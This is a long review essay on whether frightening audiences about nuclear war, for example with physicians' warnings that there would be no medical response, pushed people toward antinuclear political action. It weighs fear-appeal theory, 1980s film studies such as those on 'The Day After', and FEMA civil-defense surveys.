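The psychologist Ronald Rogers proposed protection motivation theory in 1975. As Boster and Mongeau (1984) explain in *Fear-Arousing Persuasive Messages*, Rogers thought that the urge to protect oneself depends on three beliefs: how bad the event would be (severity), how likely it is if one does nothing (vulnerability), and how well the recommended action would work (response efficacy). He multiplied them:

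motivation = severity × vulnerability × response efficacy.

If any of the three factors is zero, the motivation is also zero. Someone who thinks nuclear war is quite likely and would be terrible still has no reason to build a shelter if they think it would be useless.

Rogers later added self-efficacy to the theory. In *Protection Motivation and Self-Efficacy*, Maddux and Rogers (1983) gave 153 student smokers made-up essays that varied in how likely and how serious they made smoking diseases sound, how much quitting would help, and how well smokers could control the habit. Students were more inclined to say they would quit if the essay made disease seem more likely, quitting seem more effective, or the reader seem more able to quit. Self-efficacy also changed the effects of the disease's likelihood and quitting's effectiveness. According to *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination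 Communication Campaigns*, current versions of the theory also include the drawbacks of acting, such as expense, effort or embarrassment.

The physicians disputed only one of these beliefs about shelters, that building one would do much good. They agreed with FEMA that an attack would be dreadful, and they did not dispute that a family could pile books on a workbench. In Rogers's formula, a response efficacy near zero eliminates the motive to prepare, however frightened the family is, which is what Clayton feared.

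But nothing in the formula makes the motive for some *other* action go up. Writing to Congress has its own response efficacy and its own cost, and a lecture on burns gives no information about either. The redirection claim therefore needs a link between the two actions. Self-interest could supply one. Suppose that a person's political effort lowers the chance of war by a small amount d, and that she would survive a war with probability s. Her effort then lowers her own chance of dying in a war by

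d × (1 − s).

If she had believed FEMA's figure of 80 percent and now puts her chance of survival at 10 percent, she has four and a half times as much to gain from preventing war as before. If her earlier estimate was 30 percent, she has less than a third more to gain. If she thinks d is zero, she gains nothing in either case. One person's letter has almost no effect, so she also has to believe that she is part of a group that could succeed, a belief called collective efficacy.

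The extended parallel process model is meant to explain how people respond when they are frightened and see no way to avoid the threat. It builds on Howard Leventhal's 1970 suggestion that a frightening message can set off two processes. In danger control, people look for ways to reduce the threat. In fear control, they try to reduce their own fear. Rogers objected that Leventhal had not specified what would set off either process. Boster and Mongeau agreed, and complained that his account could fit any result.

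Kim Witte, a communication researcher, proposed a model in 1992 that predicts how people respond to health warnings. *Threat, efficacy, and the ambivalent role of COVID-19 news*, which traces the model from Leventhal through Rogers to Witte, calls it the main framework for such predictions. In Witte's model, people who see little threat ignore the message. People who see a serious threat control the danger if they believe they can do something effective, and control their fear instead if they doubt that they can. *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* lists avoidance, rejecting the message and playing down the threat among the forms of fear control.

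So the same PSR lecture could have opposite effects on two people. A man who came to find out how to protect his children would learn that he couldn't, and might then avoid the subject. A woman who was already collecting signatures for the nuclear freeze would be able to act on her fear by continuing that work.

### What the combined evidence supports

The idea that too much fear backfires goes back to a 1953 experiment on ninth graders, in which a mild talk about brushing teeth worked better than one that dwelt on oral cancer. Textbooks repeated the finding for decades. But the communication researchers Peter Sandman and JoAnn Valenti noted in *Scared stiff* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 1986) that later experiments gave it little support, and that two reviews from the early 1980s concluded that scarier messages persuade more.

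Newer meta-analyses, which pool many experiments, mostly agree. In *Appealing to Fear* (2015), Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined 248 samples totaling more than 27,000 people. Fear appeals moved attitudes, intentions and behavior by about 0.3 of a standard deviation on average, a modest effect. Messages worked better when they also told people what they could do, but they had a positive effect even without this, and the team found no conditions under which fear appeals backfired. *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy* likewise cites a meta-analysis of health messages based on Witte's model that found positive effects on behavior.

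Gjalt-Jorn Peters and colleagues reached a less favorable conclusion in *Threatening Communication* (2013). They included only experiments that varied both threat and efficacy and measured behavior, and they found that threat changed behavior only when efficacy was high. This was a more direct test of Witte's model, but only a handful of studies qualified. The dispute is still open. *Change of risk behaviour in young people*, an evaluation of an injury prevention program, concludes that fear appeals can set off opposing mechanisms.

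A frightening message probably works better when it gives people a credible action to take. It is much less certain whether a message without one does harm or just does less good.

Nearly all of this research is about things people do for themselves, like quitting smoking or getting a vaccine. A smoker who quits gets the benefit, but someone who signs a petition gets no more protection than a neighbor who doesn't. Research on protest is more relevant to the nuclear debate. Martijn van Zomeren and colleagues pooled 182 results in 2008 and found that people who believed their group could succeed were moderately more likely to join collective action. Feeling a sense of injustice and identifying with the group had effects of similar size. A larger synthesis by Maximilian Agostini and van Zomeren in 2021 again found that believing the group could succeed was one of several motives associated with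 collective action.

Neither synthesis examined what happens when people lose a means of private protection. Fear of a shared danger may not be enough on its own to lead people to collective action. In *The horror of today and the terror of tomorrow*, Uysal and colleagues (2024) looked for but did not find a causal link between people's perception of climate risks and their collective action.

### Preventable or survivable

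In 1983 the psychologists Tom Tyler and Kathleen McGraw compared antinuclear activists, survivalists and members of the general public. Their results can be organized by two questions, whether nuclear war can be prevented and whether it can be survived. Fiske (1986) used these results in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, a review of more than 50 studies, and took the public's position from other surveys.

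| | War can be survived | War cannot be survived |
|---|---|---|
| **War can be prevented** | The official case for civil defense: deter war, but prepare in case that fails | Antinuclear activists |
| **War cannot be prevented** | Survivalists | Much of the general public |

Respondents in Tyler and McGraw's Chicago sample put the chance of a nuclear war in their lifetimes at about one-half. The activists thought war more likely than the public did and worried about it more. They also believed that citizens could prevent it and had a moral duty to try, even though they blamed governments for the danger. The survivalists also thought war likely but did not report being worried. They attributed war to historical forces that neither citizens nor governments controlled.

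The public's place in the table is less certain. By 1983, about 70 percent of Americans rated their own chances in a nuclear war as poor, up from about 40 percent in the 1950s, so most belong in the right-hand column. They also had little political efficacy, but people who doubt that citizens can prevent a war may still believe that someone else can. Fiske found that the average person thought war fairly unlikely, and some people may have trusted deterrence or their leaders to keep it that way. In one survey she cites, a group labeled "romanticists" expected human goodness to prevent a nuclear war and gave the threat little thought.

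The no-medical-response message can convince people that they would not survive a nuclear war, but it gives them no reason to think war can be prevented. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 300 of 1,000 listeners think they would survive, that a quarter of those 300 think war can be prevented, and that a PSR speaker convinces all 300 that they would die. Seventy-five of them now share the activists' two beliefs, that war can be prevented but not survived. The other 225 have become fatalists, who think war can be neither prevented nor survived. The remaining 700 never expected to survive, so their beliefs don't change. The message creates more new fatalists than potential activists whenever fewer than half of the people who lose their faith in survival believe in prevention.

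The redirection claim is right only if losing hope of survival would make many of those 225 people *more* confident about prevention. The physicians told them that prevention was the only reasonable response, but an argument that prevention is necessary gives no reason to think it is possible.

Fatalists are not always in despair. The survey that found romanticists also found "altruistic fatalists", who thought nuclear war was quite possible and impossible to prevent, and concluded that they should work for the good of humanity in the meantime. They reported little anxiety. People like this might volunteer at a hospital or teach children to read, but they would have no particular reason to join the freeze movement.

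Something other than the doctors' message could convince listeners that nuclear war was preventable. Sandman and Valenti thought that millions of people had joined the freeze campaign in 1982 because it gave them a believable reason for hope. Three years later, they believed, many of those recruits no longer expected the freeze to succeed, and some had gone back to doing nothing. If they were right, the same lecture on burns and hospital beds would have recruited more people in 1982 than in 1985.

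### Why the comparison cannot show what caused what

The activists' combination of beliefs matches what the redirection claim predicts. But Tyler and McGraw compared people who already belonged to different groups and did not follow changes in anyone's beliefs, so the table does not show that people lose hope of surviving and then take up politics.

Activism could easily come before the belief that a nuclear war can't be survived. Someone who joins a peace group out of anger at Reagan will soon hear a lot about burns and fallout, and may give up hope of survival as a result. *Attitudes Toward Nuclear Disarmament and Antinuclear Activism* (Darland, 1985) can't rule this out. It compared 34 activists in East Lansing, Michigan, with 59 other people, and the activists expected a nuclear war to be more severe and had more political efficacy. But nine of the 34 came from the local chapter of PSR,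 whose members worked to tell other people how severe such a war would be. The activists were also about nine years older on average than the comparison group and had nearly two more years of education.

People may also differ long before they think about nuclear war. Fiske reports that the activists Tyler and McGraw studied felt in control of their lives in general, while the survivalists did not. Antinuclear activists also tended to have been active in other causes. Someone with a lifelong habit of going to meetings would probably have gone to freeze meetings whether or not she believed a basement shelter could protect her.

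Selecting people to study by what they do can even create a pattern that doesn't exist in the population. Imagine 1,000 people, of whom 20 percent think war can be prevented and 30 percent think it can be survived, with no connection between the two beliefs. Then 60 people hold both beliefs, 140 believe only in prevention, 240 believe only in survival and 560 hold neither. Suppose the 440 people who hold at least one belief take action and the rest don't. A researcher who interviews only the active people will find that everyone who doesn't believe in prevention believes in survival, compared with 30 percent of those who do believe in prevention. It will look as if giving up on prevention leads people to believe in survival, though the two beliefs are unrelated in the population.

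The doctors' message could also have led to protest regardless of what people believed about survival. Darland cites a 1977 study by the political scientist Alan Marsh, who found that the people most willing to protest combined high political efficacy with low trust in government. People with little efficacy were unwilling to protest however little they trusted the authorities. A lecture that contradicted FEMA's promises might therefore have led some listeners to protest by making them angry at being misled. If so, they should have reacted just as strongly to the government auditors' finding that FEMA had no money to stock its shelters, even though that finding was not evidence against shelters themselves.

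### Were audiences already numb?

Sandman and Valenti thought that by the mid-1980s frightening talks were doing more harm than good. They based their explanation on psychic numbing, an idea from Robert Jay Lifton, who had studied survivors of Hiroshima and then how Americans avoid thinking about nuclear weapons. In their account, people who seem not to care are working hard at not caring, which uses up the energy they would need to act. A little numbing is useful. Caldicott herself said that most of the time she sewed, made cakes and pretended life would go on. But Sandman and Valenti wrote that most people had numbed themselves too much.

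If that is right, more horror only makes matters worse. They compared it to showing pictures of burns to someone whose house is already on fire. Activists called Caldicott's description of an imagined attack on her listeners' own city a "bombing run". In 1984, PSR's executive director, Jane Wales, said the time for such talks had passed. She said PSR realized this when someone interrupted one to say, "We know all that, but what can we do?" The next year, an organizer of campus groups warned that courses on nuclear war were leaving many students feeling more powerless than before.

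Sandman and Valenti proposed four remedies:

- **Anger** turns people's attention outward, at whoever is responsible. A study of peace activists in the early 1960s had found that fear and anger were their most typical emotions.
- **Love** gives people someone to act for. One experiment from the 1960s, oddly enough, had tried to win support for community fallout shelters, and threats to the listener's family worked better than threats to the listener.
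- **Hope** includes confidence in the proposed solution and in one's own contribution, as well as some picture of a world without nuclear weapons.
- **Action** comes first more often than people expect. Petitioners knew that people were more likely to read a leaflet after signing than before, perhaps because they then wanted reasons for what they had done. The first step should be easy, public and likely to succeed.

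This advice is sensible, but there is little evidence for the diagnosis behind it. Sandman and Valenti admitted that there were virtually no studies of fear appeals on highly fearful audiences, let alone numb ones, partly because terrifying people for research would be unethical. The closest evidence came from experiments on generally anxious people, in which milder messages worked as well as strong ones and sometimes better. They called their view a "wager". They also acknowledged that thousands of activists traced their start to a Caldicott speech. They replied that these people had never been numb, but they had no independent way to tell who was.

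Numbing is hard to test for the same reason. Adults told interviewers that they seldom worried about nuclear war. Sandman and Valenti took this as a sign of buried terror, but the adults may simply have been telling the truth. Fiske leaned toward this simpler explanation. She described a friend who had a one-in-three chance of dying of cancer and went about her normal life. Some people called the friend brave, and others said she was in denial. Americans estimated that they faced about the same odds from nuclear war. Fiske warned that researchers who worry about the bomb as part of their job may assume that everyone else must be suppressing the same worry. Most people take little part in politics on any issue, and if they are right that their efforts would make no difference, their inaction is not irrational.

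Even Wales's anecdote is hard to explain as numbing. A numb person would have stayed home or stopped listening. The person who interrupted understood the danger and was asking for a way to reduce it, which suggests a lack of response efficacy. The psychiatrist Jerome Frank had told Sandman much the same thing in a letter, saying that the main obstacle was "neither apathy nor terror" but helplessness.

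Two of the four remedies, hope and action, should work equally well whether people are numb, frightened or merely busy. Sandman and Valenti cited a review which found that people are more inclined to act on a solution they think effective, whatever their level of fear. The case for anger as a remedy is weaker because the study behind it looked at people who were already activists, so it cannot show that anger made them activists.

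In recent research on risk, psychic numbing has acquired another meaning, usually that people's feelings do not grow in proportion to the number of victims. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports that numbing was one of several biases that raised support for nuclear strikes among nearly 3,000 Americans. That result concerns how people judge deaths their own country might cause, and it doesn't show that they had suppressed a terror of dying themselves.

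### When fear led to support for bigger bombs

Paul Boyer described a third possible outcome, besides activism and resignation, in an essay in the same issue of the Bulletin, which he reprinted in *Fallout* (Boyer 1998). He argued that PSR was repeating a campaign that atomic scientists had run forty years earlier, and that the earlier campaign had gone badly wrong.

In 1946 and 1947, scientists who had worked on the atomic bomb wanted an international body to control atomic energy, and they set out to frighten Americans into demanding one. "I write this to frighten you," the chemist Harold Urey began an article in Collier's. In a Reader's Digest story, 389,101 New Yorkers were dead or missing within six weeks. The office manager of the Atomic Scientists of Chicago advised its speakers to "scare them a little". The campaign also denied that protection was possible, much as PSR later did.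 William Higinbotham of the Federation of American Scientists told the Ad Council in 1946 that there was no defense against atomic weapons, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Atomic Energy Campaign* (2023).

At first the redirection claim would have looked right. Thousands of Americans studied the plan for international control and wrote to Congress. But the plan collapsed, the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, and when President Truman approved work on the hydrogen bomb in January 1950, the public overwhelmingly supported him. Most people had concluded that having more and bigger bombs than anyone else would keep them safe. Eugene Rabinowitch, who had helped lead the scientists' campaign, wrote in 1951 that it had left Americans "half-educated", because they had learned that the bomb was terrifying but not that negotiation was the best way to escape it.

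This case is awkward for the physicians because people who accept that they cannot survive a nuclear war and that it must be prevented can still decide to prevent it by building more weapons. They would fall in the same cell of the table as the freeze activists but vote for the other side. *Critique of nuclear extinction* describes a similar possibility after a limited nuclear war, in which governments suppress dissent and turn public outrage into military mobilization.

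Boyer's causal claim is less convincing than his history. He wrote that the arms race and anti-Soviet hysteria "were rooted in" the terror the scientists had spread. But the Soviet test and the fear of communism would have frightened Americans even without the scientists' warnings, and Boyer himself listed Soviet policy and anticommunism among the reasons the movement declined. Smithsonian Magazine instead blames the campaign's failure on disagreements and poor organization among the scientists. Nobody can say how Americans would have reacted to the hydrogen bomb if the scientists had kept quiet.

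Boyer's own book also contains a counterexample. In the 1950s, scientists warned that fallout from weapons tests was getting into pastures and rivers. He writes that activist groups mobilized the resulting fear, and that it played a crucial part in creating the pressure for the 1963 treaty that ended most tests in the atmosphere. Families could do little on their own about radioactive material drifting around the world, so the case resembles redirection. Unlike the campaigners of the 1940s, these activists could ask for one specific thing that two governments could agree to and that would plainly reduce the danger. The freeze campaign also had a specific demand, though a much larger one.

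The historian Spencer Weart, interviewed for Slate's *What Good Is Fear?*, doubts that frightening people is generally counterproductive. Both Kennedy and Khrushchev spoke privately of the end of humanity during the Cuban missile crisis, and Weart thinks years of apocalyptic stories may have helped them step back. But he also thinks nuclear fear made both sides more suspicious and helped American presidents gather power. His reading seems fair. In March 1983, when fear of war was high and the freeze was gaining support, Reagan proposed a shield in space that would destroy incoming missiles. According to Boyer, the proposal undercut the freeze campaign. If so, telling people that basement shelters could not save them had perhaps left some of them more willing to believe that a missile shield could.

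### What each account predicts

The redirection claim, the numbing account and Fiske's view that most people simply stay inactive give different predictions of how an audience will respond after hearing the no-medical-response message.

| Account | Belief that citizens can prevent war | Political action | Who changes most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redirection | Holds steady or rises | Rises | People who had counted on surviving |
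| Numbing | Falls | Falls among people who were not already active | Frightened listeners, especially after the grimmest talks |
| No effect | Stays the same | Stays the same | Almost nobody |

An average over the whole audience could hide these differences. If a talk spurs activists on and numbs everyone else, the two effects may cancel out. Even a rise in action would not prove redirection, since listeners might be responding to the speaker's anger or to the petition by the door. Redirection would mean that the rise came from people who lost faith in their own survival. If people who had always expected to die in a nuclear war respond just as strongly, the rise has another cause.

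The cleanest test would compare four versions of a talk. Two would tell listeners that they could not survive a nuclear war, and two would not mention survival. One version in each pair would also describe a political step and give reasons to think it could succeed. If the redirection hypothesis is right, denying survival should increase political action, at least among listeners who also hear about the political step. If audiences are numb, denying survival should reduce action, especially among those who hear of nothing they can do. If Fiske is right, denying survival should make little difference, whether or not the talk describes a political step.

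## Experiments and film studies on fear, efficacy and antinuclear action

No psychologist is known to have run this four-version test, but several ran fairly similar studies in the 1980s. They showed students frightening films and counted the petition signatures the students collected afterwards. They also questioned people before and after ABC's 1983 broadcast of a drama about a nuclear attack on the United States. These studies suggest that vivid accounts of nuclear war easily made people more pessimistic about surviving one, but seldom led them to take much political action.

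### Does political efficacy predict action?

Wolf, Gregory and Stephan (1986) applied Ronald Rogers's protection motivation theory to political acts instead of health habits. Fiske, who drew on their paper before it was published, reports that people were more likely to intend to get involved in antinuclear activity if they thought nuclear war was likely and would be terrible. Fiske also reports stronger intentions among people who believed that political action works and that they were capable of taking it.

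The no-medical-response message addresses only one of these beliefs, how terrible a war would be. If Wolf and his colleagues were right, the message should make people who already expect a war more willing to act, but have little effect on people who don't expect one.

Fiske calls the correlation between political efficacy and intentions "substantial by social science standards". A correlation of 0.4 would fit that description but would leave 84 percent of the variation in intentions unexplained.

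In *The Correlates of Antinuclear Activism*, Fox-Cardamone, Hinkle and Hogue (2000) asked people about their antinuclear attitudes, whether others would support them in taking action, how effective they thought they could be, and what they intended to do. They then gave them several opportunities to act. Attitudes predicted both intentions and actions, but perceived efficacy and expected support predicted neither.

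The two results may conflict less than they seem to. Fox-Cardamone and her colleagues got better predictions from attitudes toward a specific act than from attitudes toward nuclear weapons in general. Someone who thinks signing a petition is worthwhile probably thinks so partly because she expects it to help. If a statistical model includes both her attitude and her sense of efficacy, the effect of efficacy can be counted as part of the effect of attitude. The opportunities to act may also have been easy enough that people took them without expecting to achieve much.

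Neither team tried to change anyone's sense of efficacy, so even a strong link between efficacy and antinuclear action might exist because action raises efficacy. A woman might doubt that citizens can influence the government until her peace group persuades the town council to pass a freeze resolution.

### Frightening people, informing them and encouraging them

McClenney and Neiss (1989) tried to change people's sense of efficacy. In the second of three studies, they gave people one of three messages about nuclear arms control. One was meant to frighten them, one to make them feel more effective, and one only to inform them. They then recorded what people remembered and whether they took political action.

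Men who got the frightening message were less likely to act than men who got either of the other messages, while women who got it were more likely to. McClenney and Neiss attributed the difference to a "macho" response to fear that men learn.

If this result is right, a study that reports only averages could easily fail to show it. Suppose that 40 percent of both men and women act after hearing plain information, and that fear lowers the figure to 30 percent among men and raises it to 50 percent among women. In an audience of 100 men and 100 women, 80 people would act either way. A PSR speaker could have lost ten men and gained ten women by frightening them, and concluded from the total that fear had made no difference.

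The "macho" explanation is less well supported than the result itself. Fiske cites research showing that when people have an issue on their minds, their responses become more extreme in the direction they already leaned. She also cites surveys in which men were somewhat more accepting than women of the use of nuclear weapons. A frightening message might therefore have pushed many of the women toward antinuclear action and some of the men away from it, even if none of the men suppressed their fear. Differences between the sexes can also appear by chance when researchers compare enough groups, so this one needs to be replicated before anyone designs a campaign around it.

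People who showed less denial were also more likely to act. Whether this supports the idea of psychic numbing depends on how researchers measure denial. *People's Responses to Nuclear Weapons* (Kause, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) describes one nuclear anxiety scale that counts overly optimistic views of people's ability to deal with the weapons as denial. On a scale like that, an optimist who has thought about the subject and trusts deterrence may score much the same as someone who can't bear to think about it.

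*Psychological responses to the threat of nuclear war*, a University of Connecticut dissertation that seems to describe the same research, reports that the researchers also asked people how survivable they thought a nuclear war would be. They treated this belief, like spiritual outlook, as an existing difference between people and did not try to change it. They could therefore have tested whether fear affected people differently if they expected to survive, but not whether losing that expectation makes people act.

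### A physicians' film in the classroom

PSR's speakers described burns and collapsing buildings in detail because they thought abstract warnings left people unmoved. Some evidence supported this. When Fiske and two colleagues asked people in Pittsburgh what came to mind when they thought of nuclear war, the typical answer was something like "Death. Destruction. Chaos." Activists were more likely to describe screaming people and burning buildings. But activists also think about nuclear war for several minutes a day, which could by itself explain why their images were more detailed.

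*Effects of abstract and concrete antinuclear filmed presentations on participation* describes an experiment at Hofstra University that tested the idea with one of the physicians' films. The 254 undergraduates, 128 men and 126 women, came from nine classes in political science, psychology and communication. Some classes saw *The Last Epidemic*, the film of PSR's San Francisco symposium. Others saw *Preventing Nuclear War—First Step*, a film of the same length with facts about missile systems and the arms race. The rest saw no film.

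All the students could then leave their names and addresses if they wanted to know more. Those who did were mailed a one-page antinuclear petition within 24 hours and asked to sign it, collect as many other signatures as they could and return it. The outcome was the number of signatures each student gathered, a much more demanding measure than a questionnaire answer.

Students showed about the same interest and gathered about as many signatures whether they had watched *The Last Epidemic*, the factual film or no film. Students who had been politically active before were modestly more interested in hearing more.

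This study comes closest to testing the physicians' message as a whole, and its result weakens the redirection claim. It also weakens the claim that such films make people numb, since students who saw the grimmest film did no less than the others.

But the study was too small to rule out a modest effect. With about 85 students in each group, researchers would detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, the average for fear appeals in other fields, only about half the time. The true chance was lower, because whole classes watched the same film and classmates tend to resemble one another. If class membership accounted for 5 percent of the differences between students, the 254 students would provide about as much information as 108 students assigned individually, and the chance of detecting the effect would be about one in four.

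*The Last Epidemic* frightened viewers, showed them vivid images and presented the message that medicine would fail, while the factual film gave viewers reasons to worry about particular weapons. Even a clear difference in signatures would not have shown which of these features mattered.

### "The Day After"

On November 20, 1983, ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas City and the surrounding countryside. One of its main characters is a surgeon who tries to treat the injured in an overwhelmed hospital, so the film put much of the physicians' argument on screen. According to Overpeck (2012), in *'Remember! It's Only a Movie!'*, about 100 million people watched it, and 62 percent of the households watching television at the time were tuned to it. Dozens of psychologists knew the date in advance and prepared questionnaires.

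Fiske's review of their results shows that the film did change what people believed about the aftermath. Viewers became considerably more pessimistic about shelters, medical care, food supplies, social order and the country's chances of rebuilding. They also lowered their estimates of how many people would survive and of their own chances. Young people and people with little political experience were especially likely to say they had learned a lot. PSR's speakers had been trying to teach these things for years to audiences of a few hundred people.

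People also thought about nuclear war more, but only for a few weeks. This was true of people who had not seen the film as well as those who had, probably because newspapers, schools, officials and campaigners on both sides had been arguing about it since before the broadcast. Sandman and Valenti, who worried about the effects of such films, thought this one was less frightening than people had expected.

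None of the 14 reports Fiske cites found that the film changed people's views about nuclear policy. Two of the reports were news stories, and the samples ranged from single classrooms to the whole country. Fiske offers several reasons for the lack of effect. Most Americans already supported a mutual freeze, so support had little room to grow. The film did not discuss policy. And people usually get their political views from their families, their social groups and the major events of their youth, so one evening of television rarely changes them.

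Nelson and Slem (1984), in *Attitudes about Arms Control and Effects of "The Day After"*, surveyed 370 university students eight days before the film aired and ten days after, without telling them the study's purpose. Only the students who watched the film became significantly more anxious and more convinced that a nuclear war would be harmful. Their attitudes toward arms control did not change. Nelson and Slem's explanation is that these attitudes were correlated with beliefs the film did not address, about Soviet intentions and whether the United States needed more weapons than the Soviet Union.

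An older film had produced similar results. *Hiroshima-Nagasaki: 1945* uses footage that the Japanese filmmaker Akira Iwasaki shot in the two cities after the bombings. The US government kept the footage secret, and the public first saw it in 1970, after Erik Barnouw of Columbia University obtained it, according to Cal Poly Pomona's *Hiroshima, Nagasaki*. Granberg and Faye, whose study Fiske summarizes, found that the film made viewers more anxious and less eager to survive a nuclear war, but did not affect their policy preferences. Since this film showed real victims and the other was a network drama released 13 years later, the pattern probably doesn't depend on the details of either.

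### Less hope, but more intention to act

Researchers disagree about whether *The Day After* affected people's sense of political efficacy. Fiske concluded in 1986 that the film had essentially no impact, but Schofield and Pavelchak reported in *Fallout From The Day After* (1989) that it lowered people's sense of efficacy. They surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and questioned the same people again afterwards. After the film, people felt less able to help prevent a war, thought they were less likely to survive one, and had less desire to survive one. The researchers described the overall reaction as "depressive".

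Yet the same people were more likely than before to say they intended to take part in antinuclear activities, especially if they had watched the film. This is the best evidence for the redirection claim in any of these studies, because expected survival fell while the intention to act politically rose. But it doesn't fit the claim neatly, because people who turn to politics as their remaining hope should not lose faith in it at the same time. The result doesn't fit the numbing account either, since people who felt more helpless intended to do more.

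Perhaps they intended to act because they thought it was right, whether or not it would work. The activists Tyler and McGraw studied had a similar sense of moral duty. Or perhaps, after weeks of public argument about nuclear war, people felt they ought to tell an interviewer they would do something.

Average changes also can't show that the people who lost hope of surviving were the ones who decided to act. Suppose half the people surveyed lower their estimate of their own chances of survival but don't change their intentions, while the other half, who always expected to die, decide to join a peace group. On average, expectations of survival would fall and intentions to act would rise, as Schofield and Pavelchak found, even though nobody who lost hope had decided to act.

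Two days after the film aired, the West German parliament voted to accept new American missiles, and a day later Soviet negotiators walked out of the Geneva talks on such weapons. A person who felt gloomier and more inclined to protest in December may have been reacting to either event rather than to the film.

People's actions were much less dramatic than their stated intentions. Fiske reports that the film produced no flood of letters or calls to the White House, Congress, the networks or the newspapers. Some people called a toll-free number that antinuclear campaigners gave on television, and others contacted PSR and similar groups. Most of them wanted information, which is weak evidence against the numbing account.

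Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, ran random national telephone surveys before and after the film on the evening it was broadcast. They also checked how many people contacted officials, ABC, counseling services and antinuclear groups. They found no new antinuclear crusade. The one surprise was that the film seemed to help President Reagan, which they attributed to people rallying behind their leader. ABC's discussion after the film, in which Secretary of State George Shultz defended the administration's policy, may have contributed. Reagan's apparent gain is a small example of the response that troubled Boyer, in which fear of the bomb makes people trust the government that has it.

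A campaign can grow substantially without these surveys detecting it. If 100,000 of the film's 100 million viewers had joined an antinuclear group, PSR and its allies would have been overwhelmed with new members. But a national survey of 1,000 people would have found only about one of them, since they would be one viewer in a thousand. The studies therefore show that the film did not turn the public as a whole toward political action. They are much weaker evidence about whether it recruited a small minority, which matters because movements depend heavily on such minorities.

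### Why the studies disagree

Many of these researchers studied their own students. Kause and her colleagues mapped 256 articles on responses to nuclear weapons published between 1987 and January 2024. They found that 27 percent used student samples, 22 percent used representative samples of the general population, and only 4 percent studied activists. Student samples probably exaggerate some effects of a film like *The Day After*, since young people learned more from it. They may understate other effects, because less educated viewers were the most likely to report feeling more worried after the film, and student samples exclude most of them.

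The studies also disagree because researchers chose different comparisons. Suppose that the controversy around the film raised everyone's concern by 10 points, and that watching it added another 2. Comparing viewers with nonviewers would show an effect of 2 points. Comparing viewers before and after would show 12, part of which could come from the missile news. Crossen and colleagues avoided the missile news by calling people on the same evening, but they could not detect effects that took a week to appear.

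People also chose whether to watch the film. In their first study, McClenney and Neiss found that people who felt they had more control over political events were more likely to watch it, and that watching it had no significant effect. A researcher who surveyed people only afterwards would have found that viewers felt more in control than nonviewers, and might have credited the film.

Steyaert and colleagues (1985), in *When Imagination Defies Television*, predicted that viewers would become less inclined to work against nuclear war, because the film would frighten them without offering a clear way out. They tested 63 undergraduates before and after the broadcast and gave questionnaires to another 316 students who had not seen it. Viewers felt more negative about nuclear weapons afterwards. Nonviewers unexpectedly became more favorable toward nuclear warfare, perhaps because the publicity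 made them think about the subject without showing them what it would be like. With so few students followed over time, this is at most weak evidence of a shift among nonviewers, and most other studies of the film did not find one.

The gap between intentions and behavior probably explains more of the disagreement than any of this. McClenney and Neiss found that people who said they intended to act were more likely to do so. But suppose a film doubles the share of people who intend to act from 10 percent to 20, and one in four of them follows through. Participation then rises from 2.5 percent to 5. With 120 students in each group, that means six activists instead of three, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Researchers who asked about intentions would probably detect the film's effect, while researchers who counted signatures probably would not, even if they studied the same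 film and the same kind of students.

Few researchers have measured behavior well. Only 10 of the 256 articles in Kause and colleagues' map used a validated scale for action, and those scales rely on people's own reports of what they did.

### No direct test of the redirection claim

A direct test of the redirection claim would have to change people's belief in their own survival and then measure whether they took political action. None of the studies described here did this, and no experiment that did has been found, though one may exist among the many unpublished convention papers of the 1980s. Kause and her colleagues do not describe one, but their map of articles begins in 1987, after most of the work on *The Day After*, and they sorted the articles by theory, sample and measure rather than by what each experiment varied.

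Researchers had the tools for such a test by 1986. Kause and colleagues list questionnaires from the period that asked people about their chances of survival, how well shelters would work and whether medical help would be available. Another scale, from 1985, asked how often in the past four years people had taken actions such as signing a petition on nuclear weapons or steering a conversation toward the subject. Researchers could have given half of a group an accurate account of why shelters fail near a target, checked that it lowered their expectations, and offered everyone the same petition a week later.

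Such an experiment would have needed about 700 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a rise in signing from 10 percent to 15 percent. Since about 70 percent of Americans already rated their chances as poor, researchers would have had to screen roughly 4,700 people to find 1,400 who still had some hope. The Hofstra experiment had 254 students in three groups.

People who still had faith in civil defense may also have been hard to redirect toward antinuclear action. Thompson (1992), in *The Prospect of Nuclear War*, describes a 1986 study by Daniel Mayton, who compared people's views on nuclear war with whether they thought they controlled what happened to them. Those who credited luck or powerful others were more likely to think civil defense would save lives. Most of the other correlations Mayton looked at were not significant, so this one could be a fluke. If it is real,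 people who already doubted that anything they did would matter had the most faith in civil defense to lose from the doctors' message.

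## What the American public believed and demanded, 1978 to 1987

Americans' faith in civil defense and their support for preventing nuclear war both seem to have changed little in the early 1980s. They wanted evacuation plans about as much in 1987 as in 1978, and most had favored a mutual halt to the arms race long before the freeze campaign began. The number of people who marched, voted and joined groups did grow. But if losing hope of protection turned Americans toward politics on a large scale, faith in civil defense should have fallen while support for prevention rose.

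### Two surveys for FEMA

The best evidence on civil defense comes from Jiri Nehnevajsa, a sociologist at the University of Pittsburgh who had studied the subject since the 1960s. *Some Ecological Contexts of Attitudes Concerning Issues of Civil Defense* (Nehnevajsa, 1983), a report for FEMA, draws on hour-long, in-person interviews with 1,620 adults in the last weeks of 1978. Nehnevajsa's center questioned another 1,595 adults by telephone in May and June 1987, and *Some Issues in Emergency Management* (Nehnevajsa, 1987) compares some of the answers from the two surveys.

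| | 1978 | 1987 |
|---|---|---|
| Want national plans to evacuate high-risk areas | 78.2% | 76.7% |
| Would leave if the President recommended it | 70.2% | 73.1% |
| Think there would not be enough time to evacuate | 60.5% | 57.4% |

With samples of this size, chance alone could produce differences of about three points. So public support for evacuation planning was about the same before FEMA's plan to evacuate the cities as it was after the plan ended amid ridicule and local refusals.

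Most people wanted an evacuation plan but did not expect to have time to use it. In 1987, 38 percent thought a nuclear war would come without warning. Nehnevajsa's explanation is that people assumed a President would recommend evacuation only if there was time for it. They may also have seen no harm in having a plan, since the question did not mention its cost.

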